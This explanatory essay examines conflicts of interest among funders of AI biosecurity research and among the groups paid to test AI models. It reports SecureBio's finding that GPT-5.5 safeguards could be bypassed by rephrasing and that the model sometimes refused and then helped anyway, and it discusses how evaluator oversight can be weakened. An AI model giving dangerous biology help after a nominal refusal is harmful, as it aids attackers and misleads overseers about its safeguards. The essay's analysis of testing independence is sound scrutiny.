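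Moskovitz bought the Anthropic shares himself. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds AI safety groups, led that investment round in May 2021.

Muehlhauser was Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy while he was one of Anthropic's four directors. Levine said that Muehlhauser "holds no financial interest" in Anthropic. But Muehlhauser had duties to the company while working on the kind of policy that would regulate it, as did Jason Matheny of RAND, who was briefly an Anthropic trustee.

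Karnofsky had the most serious conflict in 2023. He was then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and had previously been its chief executive. He had also once been the roommate of Daniela Amodei's brother Dario, who runs Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. She is also one of the seven co-founders whose joint company controls 50.1% of the votes on most matters. On the day of the filing, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares.

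This conflict is serious by nearly all the criteria of the 2009 medical report, because the relationship is very close, the sums are very large, and a director of strategy has a lot of discretion. It matters less for biology than for AI policy, because other staff, such as Andrew Snyder-Beattie, handled grants to biosecurity groups. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), so he no longer holds a post at the foundation while his wife helps run the company.

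Other staff have made the same move. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described joining the foundation full-time in 2019 and later leading the team that examined the beliefs, particularly about AI, behind its choice of causes. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. A possible future job is also a secondary interest, and it is much harder to declare than a shareholding because the person may not know about it yet. But people who think AI is dangerous and want to work on the problem have a limited number of employers to choose from, so some staff would move between the two organisations even if neither was trying to influence the other.

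### How a warning about viruses could raise a share price

The alleged financial motive is that regulation would make Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic more valuable. According to this claim, researchers funded by the foundation warn that AI could help people make biological weapons, and lawmakers respond by requiring licences for advanced models or restricting open-weight ones. Only a few rich companies could meet the requirements, so Anthropic would have fewer competitors.

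It is well documented that Gopal and colleagues wanted developers of open models to carry insurance against catastrophes, and that Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed licences to congressional staff. But the executive order of October 2023 required only reports, and companies could still publish their models' weights. Since there was no licensing law, any gains in Moskovitz's shares in those years did not come from one.

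Whether licences would help the leading companies is more disputed. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, said that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed, and thought that any limit on who may work on risky AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. He said the network's message to lawmakers was an attempt to frighten them and then present the network as their only source of help.

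Levine replied that the opposite was true. Rules for the most advanced models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies that already had vast resources. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would be exempt.

Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, security and legal work, and applies only to very large models. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains small models pays nothing, while a company with $10 billion in revenue pays the full amount. But if the start-up wants to train a very large model to compete with that company, the licence will cost it half its revenue, compared with 0.2% for its rival. Levine's argument therefore holds for a firm with a niche product, but not for one that hopes to become the next Anthropic, which is the kind of firm an Anthropic shareholder would worry about.

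The argument also depends on what the licence involves. Having to send test results to the government would deter hardly any company that can afford to train a very large model. An official's power to refuse or delay a release would be a much bigger obstacle, especially for a company without lobbyists.

The critics' case is most convincing when applied to limits on open-weight models. Levine's reply does not address these limits, although they were the proposals most closely connected to the biology papers. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor users or withdraw the model, so it would struggle to meet a legal duty to prevent misuse, whatever its size. Companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, would then face less competition from models that anyone can download for free.

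In September 2026, after Dario Amodei had called for slower progress in AI, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reproduces the post. The sentence Palihapitiya quoted from Amodei was about slowing improvements in AI models' capabilities and did not mention open source, so that part was Palihapitiya's interpretation.

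A shareholder can benefit from a policy without having supported it for that reason, and the timing weakens the claim about motive. Open Philanthropy first gave money to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in October 2016, more than four years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so the foundation's fear of engineered pandemics cannot have come from that investment.

The amounts also make a financial motive less plausible. Politico put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023. He did not supply all of the $124 million invested in 2021, but even that full amount would have been less than 1% of his fortune. He was already giving away far more than he could have hoped to gain from a licensing law. Meta, which he had co-founded as Facebook, was the leading developer of open-weight models at the time. If he still owned many Meta shares, a limit on open models might have hurt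 one of his holdings while it helped another.

These facts make profit a poor explanation for why the foundation began warning about biological catastrophes, though they don't remove the conflict of interest. Profit is a somewhat better explanation for why the foundation might have preferred one remedy to another in 2023, but its general beliefs explain that preference just as well.

### The shares leave Moskovitz's hands

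In 2023 Moskovitz pledged that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety and security of powerful AI. No outsider could hold him to the pledge, and he could have changed his mind as the shares rose.

The 2025 transfer of the shares, then reportedly worth about $500 million, fulfilled the promise. Because a donor cannot simply take back a gift to a charity, Moskovitz and Tuna no longer get richer when Anthropic's value rises. Their charity does, and it pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, so such a rise now means more money for the causes Moskovitz cares about.

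How much this matters depends on what the shares are now worth. Kevin Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, put them at more than $7.7 billion in September. No filing or statement by the foundation supports his estimate, so it is only a rough guide.

The growth of the co-founders' holdings suggests that he has the right order of magnitude. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the seven founders' shares at about $99 billion at the latest private price. Anthropic then went public in November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At the IPO price, 80% of the founders' holdings was worth $112 billion, which puts their full holdings at about $140 billion. If Bass used the same private price and the charity had sold none of its shares,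 they would have been worth nearly $11 billion at the IPO price.

Anthropic's filing is unlikely to disclose the holding, because a company going public has to name an outside investor only if that investor owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A holding of $11 billion would be less than 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. American foundations publish annual tax returns that list their investments, usually a year or so late. If Good Ventures holds the shares directly, its return should eventually show their value.

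Even the lower figure would make a large difference to grants. Private foundations in the United States generally have to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, which comes to $25 million on a holding of $500 million and $385 million on a holding of $7.7 billion. The larger amount is nearly six times what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025. The foundation could spend the extra money on malaria or farm animals, but a biosecurity group hoping for a bigger grant would still have reason to be pleased when Anthropic did well.

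### Whether grantees have to protect Anthropic

Bass built a much broader accusation on this. He described an "Anthropic Network" in which the shares fund groups that warn about AI, the warnings create demand for regulation, both help Anthropic grow, and that growth funds more warnings. In his view, the groups that receive the money cannot risk harming the company. He focused especially on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and called for a congressional investigation.

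The dependence he describes is real but weak for any individual researcher. A study of whether students with a chatbot can grow a virus would hardly change the price of a company worth over a trillion dollars. If it did, the researchers would receive only a small and uncertain part of the gain, through a foundation that might not renew their grant. They have much more reason to care what the foundation's programme officers think of their work, and they would have that reason even if Moskovitz had no connection to Anthropic.

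Bass also wrote that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". A grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a payment from the company, which has no say in the grant. A grantee that wanted to protect Anthropic's share price would have reason to exaggerate the dangers of rival and open-weight models and to play down those of Claude. A biosecurity group that published alarming results about Anthropic's models would therefore be acting against the interest that Bass attributes to it.

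The people he groups together also do not always get along. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. People who fall out with a company may still depend on its shares, but they are unlikely to be following a common plan.

New donors may pose the greater risk. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, called Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for charitable money from the new AI fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired away one of Coefficient Giving's senior staff. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organization was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said he had basically no idea how much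 money would arrive, because the donors were individuals making their own choices.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, though Sataua notes that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If much of this money reaches Coefficient Giving, many of its donors will personally own AI shares, as Moskovitz did until 2025, and far more of them than he did. At the November price, a founder who gave away the full 80% would still have about $4 billion.

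Stan warned that outside scrutiny of AI was becoming tied to the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. If those valuations collapsed, groups that study biological risks could lose funding just as struggling AI companies looked for savings, perhaps in their own safety work. The foundation could reduce this risk, and most of the conflict of interest, by selling its Anthropic shares as soon as it can and buying a broad mix of other investments.

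### Shares for mosquito nets

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic filed to go public, the Against Malaria Foundation announced that Coefficient Giving had promised to give it any shares received from investments in AI and biosecurity companies. Coefficient Giving will hand over the shares immediately, so that "by default" neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies it funds. The foundation warned its other donors that the gift would produce no cash for some time and that its value was uncertain.

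The promise covers Coefficient Giving's future investments. Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares personally in 2021, so they seem to fall outside it. The promise is still useful because investments in biosecurity companies could create a more direct conflict than the Anthropic shares did. Suppose the foundation owned part of a company that sells software for screening DNA orders, and the foundation's grantees persuaded Congress to make screening compulsory. The law would bring the company new customers, but under the new policy the foundation's profits would pay for mosquito nets in poor countries instead of more biosecurity grants.

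The separation is not quite complete. Coefficient Giving has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and in August 2026 made a grant for its net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the donated shares became very valuable, Coefficient Giving might decide that the charity needed less of its money and spend the savings elsewhere, including on biosecurity. Giving the shares to a charity that Coefficient Giving had never planned to fund would have avoided this. But the connection is remote, and few foundations do as much to give up the returns on their investments.

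### From ethics complaint to political campaign

In 2023 these charges came mostly from academics, ethics specialists and reporters. By late 2025 a White House adviser, David Sacks, was also making them. He wrote on X that public distrust of AI had been manufactured, and cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture (Fortune, November 2025).

Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism: Moskovitz, Tallinn, cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. By her count, these donors have put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

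The map is good evidence that the funding is concentrated, which Coefficient Giving's own figures also suggest, but it is weaker evidence for Sacks's claim. Money to "study or reduce" a risk includes pay for engineers who work on making models safer, most of whom never address the public. Counting their salaries as campaign spending makes the campaign look larger than it is. A count of groups also does not show how much each depends on these donors, because a university laboratory with one small grant counts the same as an advocacy group with no other income.

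The map also has little to do with biological weapons. Finding out how much of the research on AI and biology had the same few sponsors would require separating the grants for that research from the rest, then finding the studies with other funding. The earlier comparison of ten studies shows how much the answer can depend on which studies are included.

A later report, the Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, gives even larger figures. It claims that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. On these figures, about 86% of the total has not yet been spent. The report describes this funding as a pipeline for left-of-centre causes, undisclosed political money and regulation aimed at the Trump administration.

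The *New York Post* then presented the $5.9 billion as spending by "doomers", with Coefficient Giving at the centre. If that means spending on warnings about AI, it cannot be right, because Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding across 2024 and 2025, and it has spent heavily on global health for years. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary on the coverage, calls the newspaper's account deceptive. It quotes a passage in which the *Post* includes both gifts to AI safety organisations and donations to candidates in a total of $611 million. The Bull Moose Project calls the same sum political giving.

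The campaign peaked in September 2026, after Altman, Dario Amodei and others in the industry called for AI development to slow down. Trump dismissed the fears behind such calls as a hoax. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. The White House accused it in a memo of preferring to save "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare.

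These statements are about the speed of AI development, competition with China and the military's freedom to use AI. Readers could check almost nothing in them against a study of biological risk, and even if they were all fair, they would not show whether a chatbot helps a novice grow a virus.

### What the accusers stand to gain

The accusers also have interests. Nolan and Forlini report that the administration feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown in AI could bring down the stock market. They describe the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit wider concern about AI before it produces legislation. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists often own stakes in technology startups that new rules would affect. The case for disclosing Moskovitz's shares applies equally to the investments of any official or adviser who attacks AI regulation.

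AI companies have also funded both sides of the political argument. In the 2026 primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, Alex Bores made technology regulation central to his campaign. According to Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending in her newsletter, a political action committee backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.3 million trying to defeat him, while one backed by Anthropic spent about $3.5 million supporting him.

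Nine years after the 2017 grant, OpenAI was helping to pay for a campaign against a candidate who wanted more regulation, which weakens some critics' claim that the grant shows OpenAI and Open Philanthropy share an agenda. But Anthropic's spending does support part of the critics' account. The company spent millions to elect someone who favoured rules for its own industry, and it may have expected those rules to suit it, thought them necessary, or both. Neither campaign spending nor Moskovitz's shareholdings are enough to tell these motives apart.

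Sacks's claim that someone manufactured the public's distrust of AI has not held up well. A Politico poll cited by Nolan and Forlini found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration began its attacks. Advocacy groups have probably contributed to this fear, but so have the heads of AI companies, who can get publicity without Moskovitz's funding.

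### The movement's answers

Effective altruists have mostly replied that their critics misunderstand the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them in good faith, and that it should explain itself better. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that effective altruism had no leader or spokesperson, although this sometimes meant nobody told its side of the story. Others at a conference in New York rejected the idea that effective altruists all think alike.

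The movement's lack of a leader is a fair answer to the claim that it is a cartel, but not to the complaint about money. Thousands of members can disagree while one foundation pays for most of the movement's work on a subject, as Open Philanthropy did for AI and biology in 2023. Berger's reply to Smith dealt more directly with the funder. He said that the label had "a lot of baggage", that many of his staff came from outside the movement, and that Coefficient Giving still paid for much of the movement's infrastructure. He defended the early interest in AI as a bet on an unlikely but enormous outcome, and he thought the bet had "aged really well".

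Robinson also said that global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. That fits the past giving of the movement's largest funder, but AI's share may be growing. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, and Smith put its total giving for the year at about $2 billion.

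## AI companies that pay the groups testing their models for biological risk

An AI company that pays for a safety test of its own model creates pressure to understate the danger, because an alarming result could delay a release or attract regulators. Critics of Open Philanthropy fear the opposite, that its money led researchers to exaggerate the danger. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, takes money from both Open Philanthropy and AI companies. In August 2026, while still testing OpenAI's models, it also announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business.

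### Who pays for a test

SecureBio has two divisions. Detection sequences genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs to look for new outbreaks, and the AI division tests whether models can help with harmful biology. Jeff Kaufman, who leads Detection, wrote in *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding* that the company whose model is being tested typically pays for the test.

The AI division has other income. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) mentions a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum (the AI companies' industry body), licence fees from AI companies, and government contracts in the United States and the European Union. It gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the division depends on the companies whose models it tests. The division tripled its staff in 2025, so its payroll is now much larger.

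Paying testers is normal practice. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as cash or free use of its models, though some decline it, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says payment never depends on the result.

A tester can be lenient without falsifying anything, for example by spending fewer hours trying to get around a model's safeguards or by putting a reassuring finding first in the summary. If a tester stops early and finds nothing wrong, readers will have trouble telling the result from that of a thorough test of a safe model.

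Payment from an AI company probably influences some findings more than others. A high score on a biology test may help the company sell its model to drug researchers, so a tester has little commercial reason to understate it. Evidence of weak safeguards has no such benefit. Money from a foundation worried about catastrophes might encourage testers to overstate risk. The two pressures need not cancel out, because a tester could exaggerate how much a model's knowledge would help an attacker and also overrate its safeguards.

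SecureBio's AI division has another conflict of interest that has received less attention. It supplied AI companies with training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out, and this work went into several leading models. If the division later tests one of those models, it is partly evaluating its own work. Keeping the division separate from Detection does not remove this conflict, because the same division both supplies the material and tests the models.

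### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

In May 2025 Kaufman met Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at OpenAI and was thinking about how to prepare for models that could help attackers cause pandemics. When Kaufman told his team about their call, the main response was "maybe start with not making models that can do that?" Shavit and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later moved from the company to the foundation, and the talks continued there.

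Within a year, SecureBio plans to use the grant to help Detection get results within three days of collecting a sample, down from fourteen, and to extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities. One year of the OpenAI Foundation's money is nearly twice the combined value of six grants to SecureBio in Open Philanthropy's grants database. Those grants total about $9.2 million, including $4 million in general support, with some of the money spread over three years. Coefficient Giving has given more since then.

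The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI are legally separate, but their boards are almost identical and the foundation's wealth grows with the company's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The foundation also plans to support independent testing of AI models, so it could offer money to SecureBio's AI division as well.

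Kaufman worries about "a subtle drift towards being more generous", though he does not expect anyone to ask SecureBio to soften a report. The AI division might hold back criticism of OpenAI because colleagues in Detection hope for another grant. He has the same concern about donations from Anthropic employees, since SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too. He asked readers to point out anything SecureBio published that was unfairly positive, or that was unfairly negative in order to prove its independence. He said he would object publicly, and resign if necessary, if anyone used Detection's funding to pressure the AI division.

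His largest concern is that OpenAI could cite the grant as proof that it takes biological risk seriously, and so escape pressure to do something more expensive and more useful. This could happen even if every SecureBio report were honest, so rules about how the AI division works cannot prevent it.

Kaufman also considered whether better detection would make AI companies less careful. He thought the effect was real but small, because the grant would only help SecureBio notice some attacks sooner, and companies had legal and reputational reasons to keep their safeguards. A reader objected that those reasons had not stopped OpenAI from being reckless. Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless, but replied that commercial pressure already outweighed those reasons and that one grant would hardly change this.

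Kaufman estimated that refusing all money linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. If SecureBio also refused money from Anthropic employees and from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors' charity holds Anthropic shares, it would probably have to make Detection much smaller or do work it considered less valuable. The same reader argued that a multi-year grant would have left SecureBio more independent. Kaufman said he had asked for only one year and that this might have been a mistake. It probably was, because Detection may be looking for its next grant in 2027 while the AI division is testing OpenAI's next models.

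OpenAI has also funded biosecurity work directly. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* describes OpenAI's grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a project on sharing information across borders about AI-related biological threats. The initiative was one of 14 organisations that shared $1 million, and each could also receive up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

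### A critical report while the grant was pending

Kaufman's best evidence that SecureBio can resist this pressure is SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested two early versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI paid for the work. OpenAI's usual biology filters were off, so the testers could see how the model itself behaved. The model scored higher than the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests, and three specialists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with it.

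SecureBio found that the model usually steered risky requests towards something safer, but people could sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing the request. In some tests the model refused and then gave useful help anyway. After months of encouraging signs, the grant was at its most delicate stage and still undecided. The AI division's leaders knew this when they published the criticism.

This shows that the prospect of $17.2 million did not stop SecureBio from publishing an unwelcome finding. It is weaker evidence about drift, because nobody knows what SecureBio would have written without the grant. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent tester would publish a criticism like this 90% of the time when it was warranted, and a tester that had grown lenient would do so 60% of the time. If the two were equally likely at the start, one critical report would raise the chance that the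 tester is independent from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. One report would be strong evidence of independence only if lenient testers hardly ever published such criticism.

SecureBio's opening summary described the model's refusals in conversation as "relatively robust." Only the body of the report covered the tests where the model refused and then helped, on which Kaufman later called the safeguards "illusory." The summary may be a fair account of mixed results, and in it SecureBio did warn that the model could help experts plan something harmful. But a lenient tester might also choose a mild summary, since changing the emphasis is much easier than changing a score.

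The criticism may also have harmed OpenAI less than it seems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, says the company was releasing the model with its strongest safeguards to date. SecureBio's findings don't contradict this, because the group tested the model without the filters customers would face.

SecureBio's next report was harder to dismiss. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release in June, SecureBio tested how well the model distinguished dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk questions, while the best models refused over 90%. SecureBio published these figures in its public summary two months before it announced the grant. In the summary, it also thanks OpenAI's safety team for the chance to test the model and says it looks forward to more work with AI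 companies. Two critical reports are better evidence of independence than one, but a tester can publish accurate scores and still need the company's goodwill.

### What SecureBio's controls leave open

SecureBio's AI and Detection divisions have separate leaders. Nobody in Detection reviews the AI division's reports before publication, so the people hoping for another grant cannot edit them. But in February 2026 SecureBio had a single executive director, Ben Mueller, and anyone in that job has to care about both divisions' income. Staff in the AI division can also work out, without being told, that a harsh report might cost their colleagues funding. The divisions sometimes work together, and the AI division helped build a tool that Detection uses to sort suspicious genetic sequences.

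SecureBio's Detection and AI divisions also have separate budgets. The OpenAI Foundation grant is held in its own account, and its terms allow SecureBio to spend it only on Detection. The grant therefore cannot pay the AI division's salaries, but it could still benefit that division indirectly. If the grant covers $1 million of Detection costs that SecureBio had planned to pay from its general funds, SecureBio can give that $1 million to the AI division instead. There is no sign that SecureBio has done this.

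The separation does not cover testing fees, which go directly to the AI division. Kaufman considers those fees a closer tie than the grant. Under its rules for the fees, SecureBio accepts no payment that depends on results and lets no AI company control its research. A company that dislikes an honest report must still pay for it, but can hire another tester next time.

SecureBio keeps some test questions private and forbids companies from training on any of them. These rules make it harder for a company to inflate or hide what its model can do. They protect less against a lenient tester, although fixed questions and scoring leave less room for opinion than a conversation with the model does.

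The grant places no limits on what SecureBio may publish. Under its own rules, SecureBio controls its methods, analysis and writing. AI companies see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide unfavourable results.

OpenAI's standard terms seem to give testers less freedom to publish. Contract excerpts it released in 2025 require testers to get its written approval before publishing, and treat results from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts are illustrative, so SecureBio may have negotiated better terms. If it did not, it has the least freedom to publish before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful.

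SecureBio may also be unable to close some gaps in what it publishes. It releases its own report only "where public disclosure is appropriate" and withholds details that could help an attacker. Both practices are sensible in biology, and SecureBio promises to tell readers if an omission materially affects its conclusions. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a report is missing because publishing it would be dangerous or because it would embarrass a customer.

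### Free access can also create pressure

Kaufman worries less about the fees than about the companies' power to decide who may test their models and on what terms. A tester who offends a company may not get early access to its next model. As far as he knows, companies often allow only a short time for testing or insist on leaving the safeguards on, so the tester can't measure what the model could do without them.

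Other testing groups have different rules about money. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and METR studies whether developers could lose control of them. Neither specialises in biology, but both need the same companies to give them access to models. The table draws on Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and METR's account of its funding.

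| Group | Payment for tests | Other money linked to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Accepts it for some tests | Takes donations from Anthropic employees and, for Detection, the OpenAI Foundation's grant |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for the market rate | Refuses other grants and investments from organisations it tests |
| METR | Accepts none, but uses free access to models | Refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies |

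Apollo also excludes staff from a company's tests if they have a financial interest in that company. Its ban on other grants would rule out one from OpenAI itself, but might not cover one from the legally separate foundation.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that the organization was open to donations from AI companies' employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR has since stopped taking employees' donations. Barnes also listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives, and METR still relies on that access.

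METR takes no money from AI companies, but its experience suggests that refusing payment does not remove the pressure to accommodate them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admitted that its need for good relationships with companies had affected some of its judgement calls. For example, it had been fairly reluctant to challenge the cuts they wanted. This is the kind of drift Kaufman fears.

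OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) said they had informally agreed to check only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

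### Other ways to pay for tests

AI companies can also pay through the Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund Active Site's laboratory trial. The trial gave beginners models from three companies, so a bad result would not have embarrassed any one company in particular. The registered outcome and blind assessment that Hong and colleagues used protected the findings better than paying through the Forum did, because the companies behind the Forum share an interest in reassuring results. The Forum has also given grants to SecureBio, which tests individual companies' models and so indirectly receives company money.

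Contributors to Tech Policy Press proposed a larger common fund that AI companies would all pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and supply the first money. The contributors argue that philanthropy has helped but is too unpredictable to support enough testing. A common fund would stop a tester from depending on one customer, but only if someone other than the companies chose the testers. It would also need a rule on access, since a company could pay its share and still turn away a tester it disliked.

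Testing groups can get funding from governments instead of AI companies. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would spend three years developing biological tests for the European Commission's AI Office, as part of a group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI. It already had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under these contracts, SecureBio answers to public bodies that want to know whether a model is dangerous. But it still sells tests to AI companies, so the government contracts only reduce its dependence on them.

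Some governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluations gain legitimacy when the testers have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. It also thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. But governments have interests too, and one that wants businesses to adopt AI may not welcome an alarming result. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, issued guidance for outside testers. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives trust and "confident adoption" of AI as reasons for the work.

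Kaufman thinks the best remedy, though imperfect, would be for governments to require companies to give testers access to their models. Officials could then also decide which payments and donations testers may take. A tester could harshly criticise one model without losing access to the next, even if the company still paid for the testing.

### What readers learn about the money

SecureBio promises to disclose in every public report whether a company paid it. Its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol test does not mention payment. The summary would be a better place for the disclosure than the full technical report, which a busy official may never open.

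SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for outside testers that covers independence, access and transparency. A separate standard, STREAM, covers what companies should report about their own tests for chemical and biological dangers. METR (2025) contributed to both. In its guidance, the Canadian government asks testers to explain why they designed a test and which risks it addresses (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). These explanations help readers judge the choice of test, but readers also need to know who paid for the test.

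AI companies do not always name the outside groups that test their models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, OpenAI named several, including METR and Apollo. Another company said it used outside organisations but preferred not to identify them, so the public cannot check them for conflicts of interest.

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, have different disclosure rules. The main server for health research asks authors to declare their funding and competing interests, but the one that carries most AI papers does not. This helps explain why Hong and colleagues listed their funders in detail while the MIT classroom paper listed none.

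Think tanks mostly write their own conflict-of-interest rules, though some government money comes with conditions. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) applies a federal regulation to researchers whose work the US Public Health Service funds. The procedure does not cover work that RAND pays for with private gifts, so it would not have required RAND to disclose whether Open Philanthropy's gifts paid for its study of attack planning. RAND's general conflict-of-interest policy still applies to work funded by gifts.

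Medical journals usually require more disclosure. NHMA's *Policy Guidelines*, the rules of one small journal, require authors to declare grants "received or pending" and to state that no close relative has an interest that could have influenced the research. SecureBio's staff knew in April 2026 that Detection was hoping for money from the OpenAI Foundation, but SecureBio did not announce the grant until August. Under the journal's rule on pending grants, authors in that position would have had to declare the application alongside their findings on GPT-5.5.
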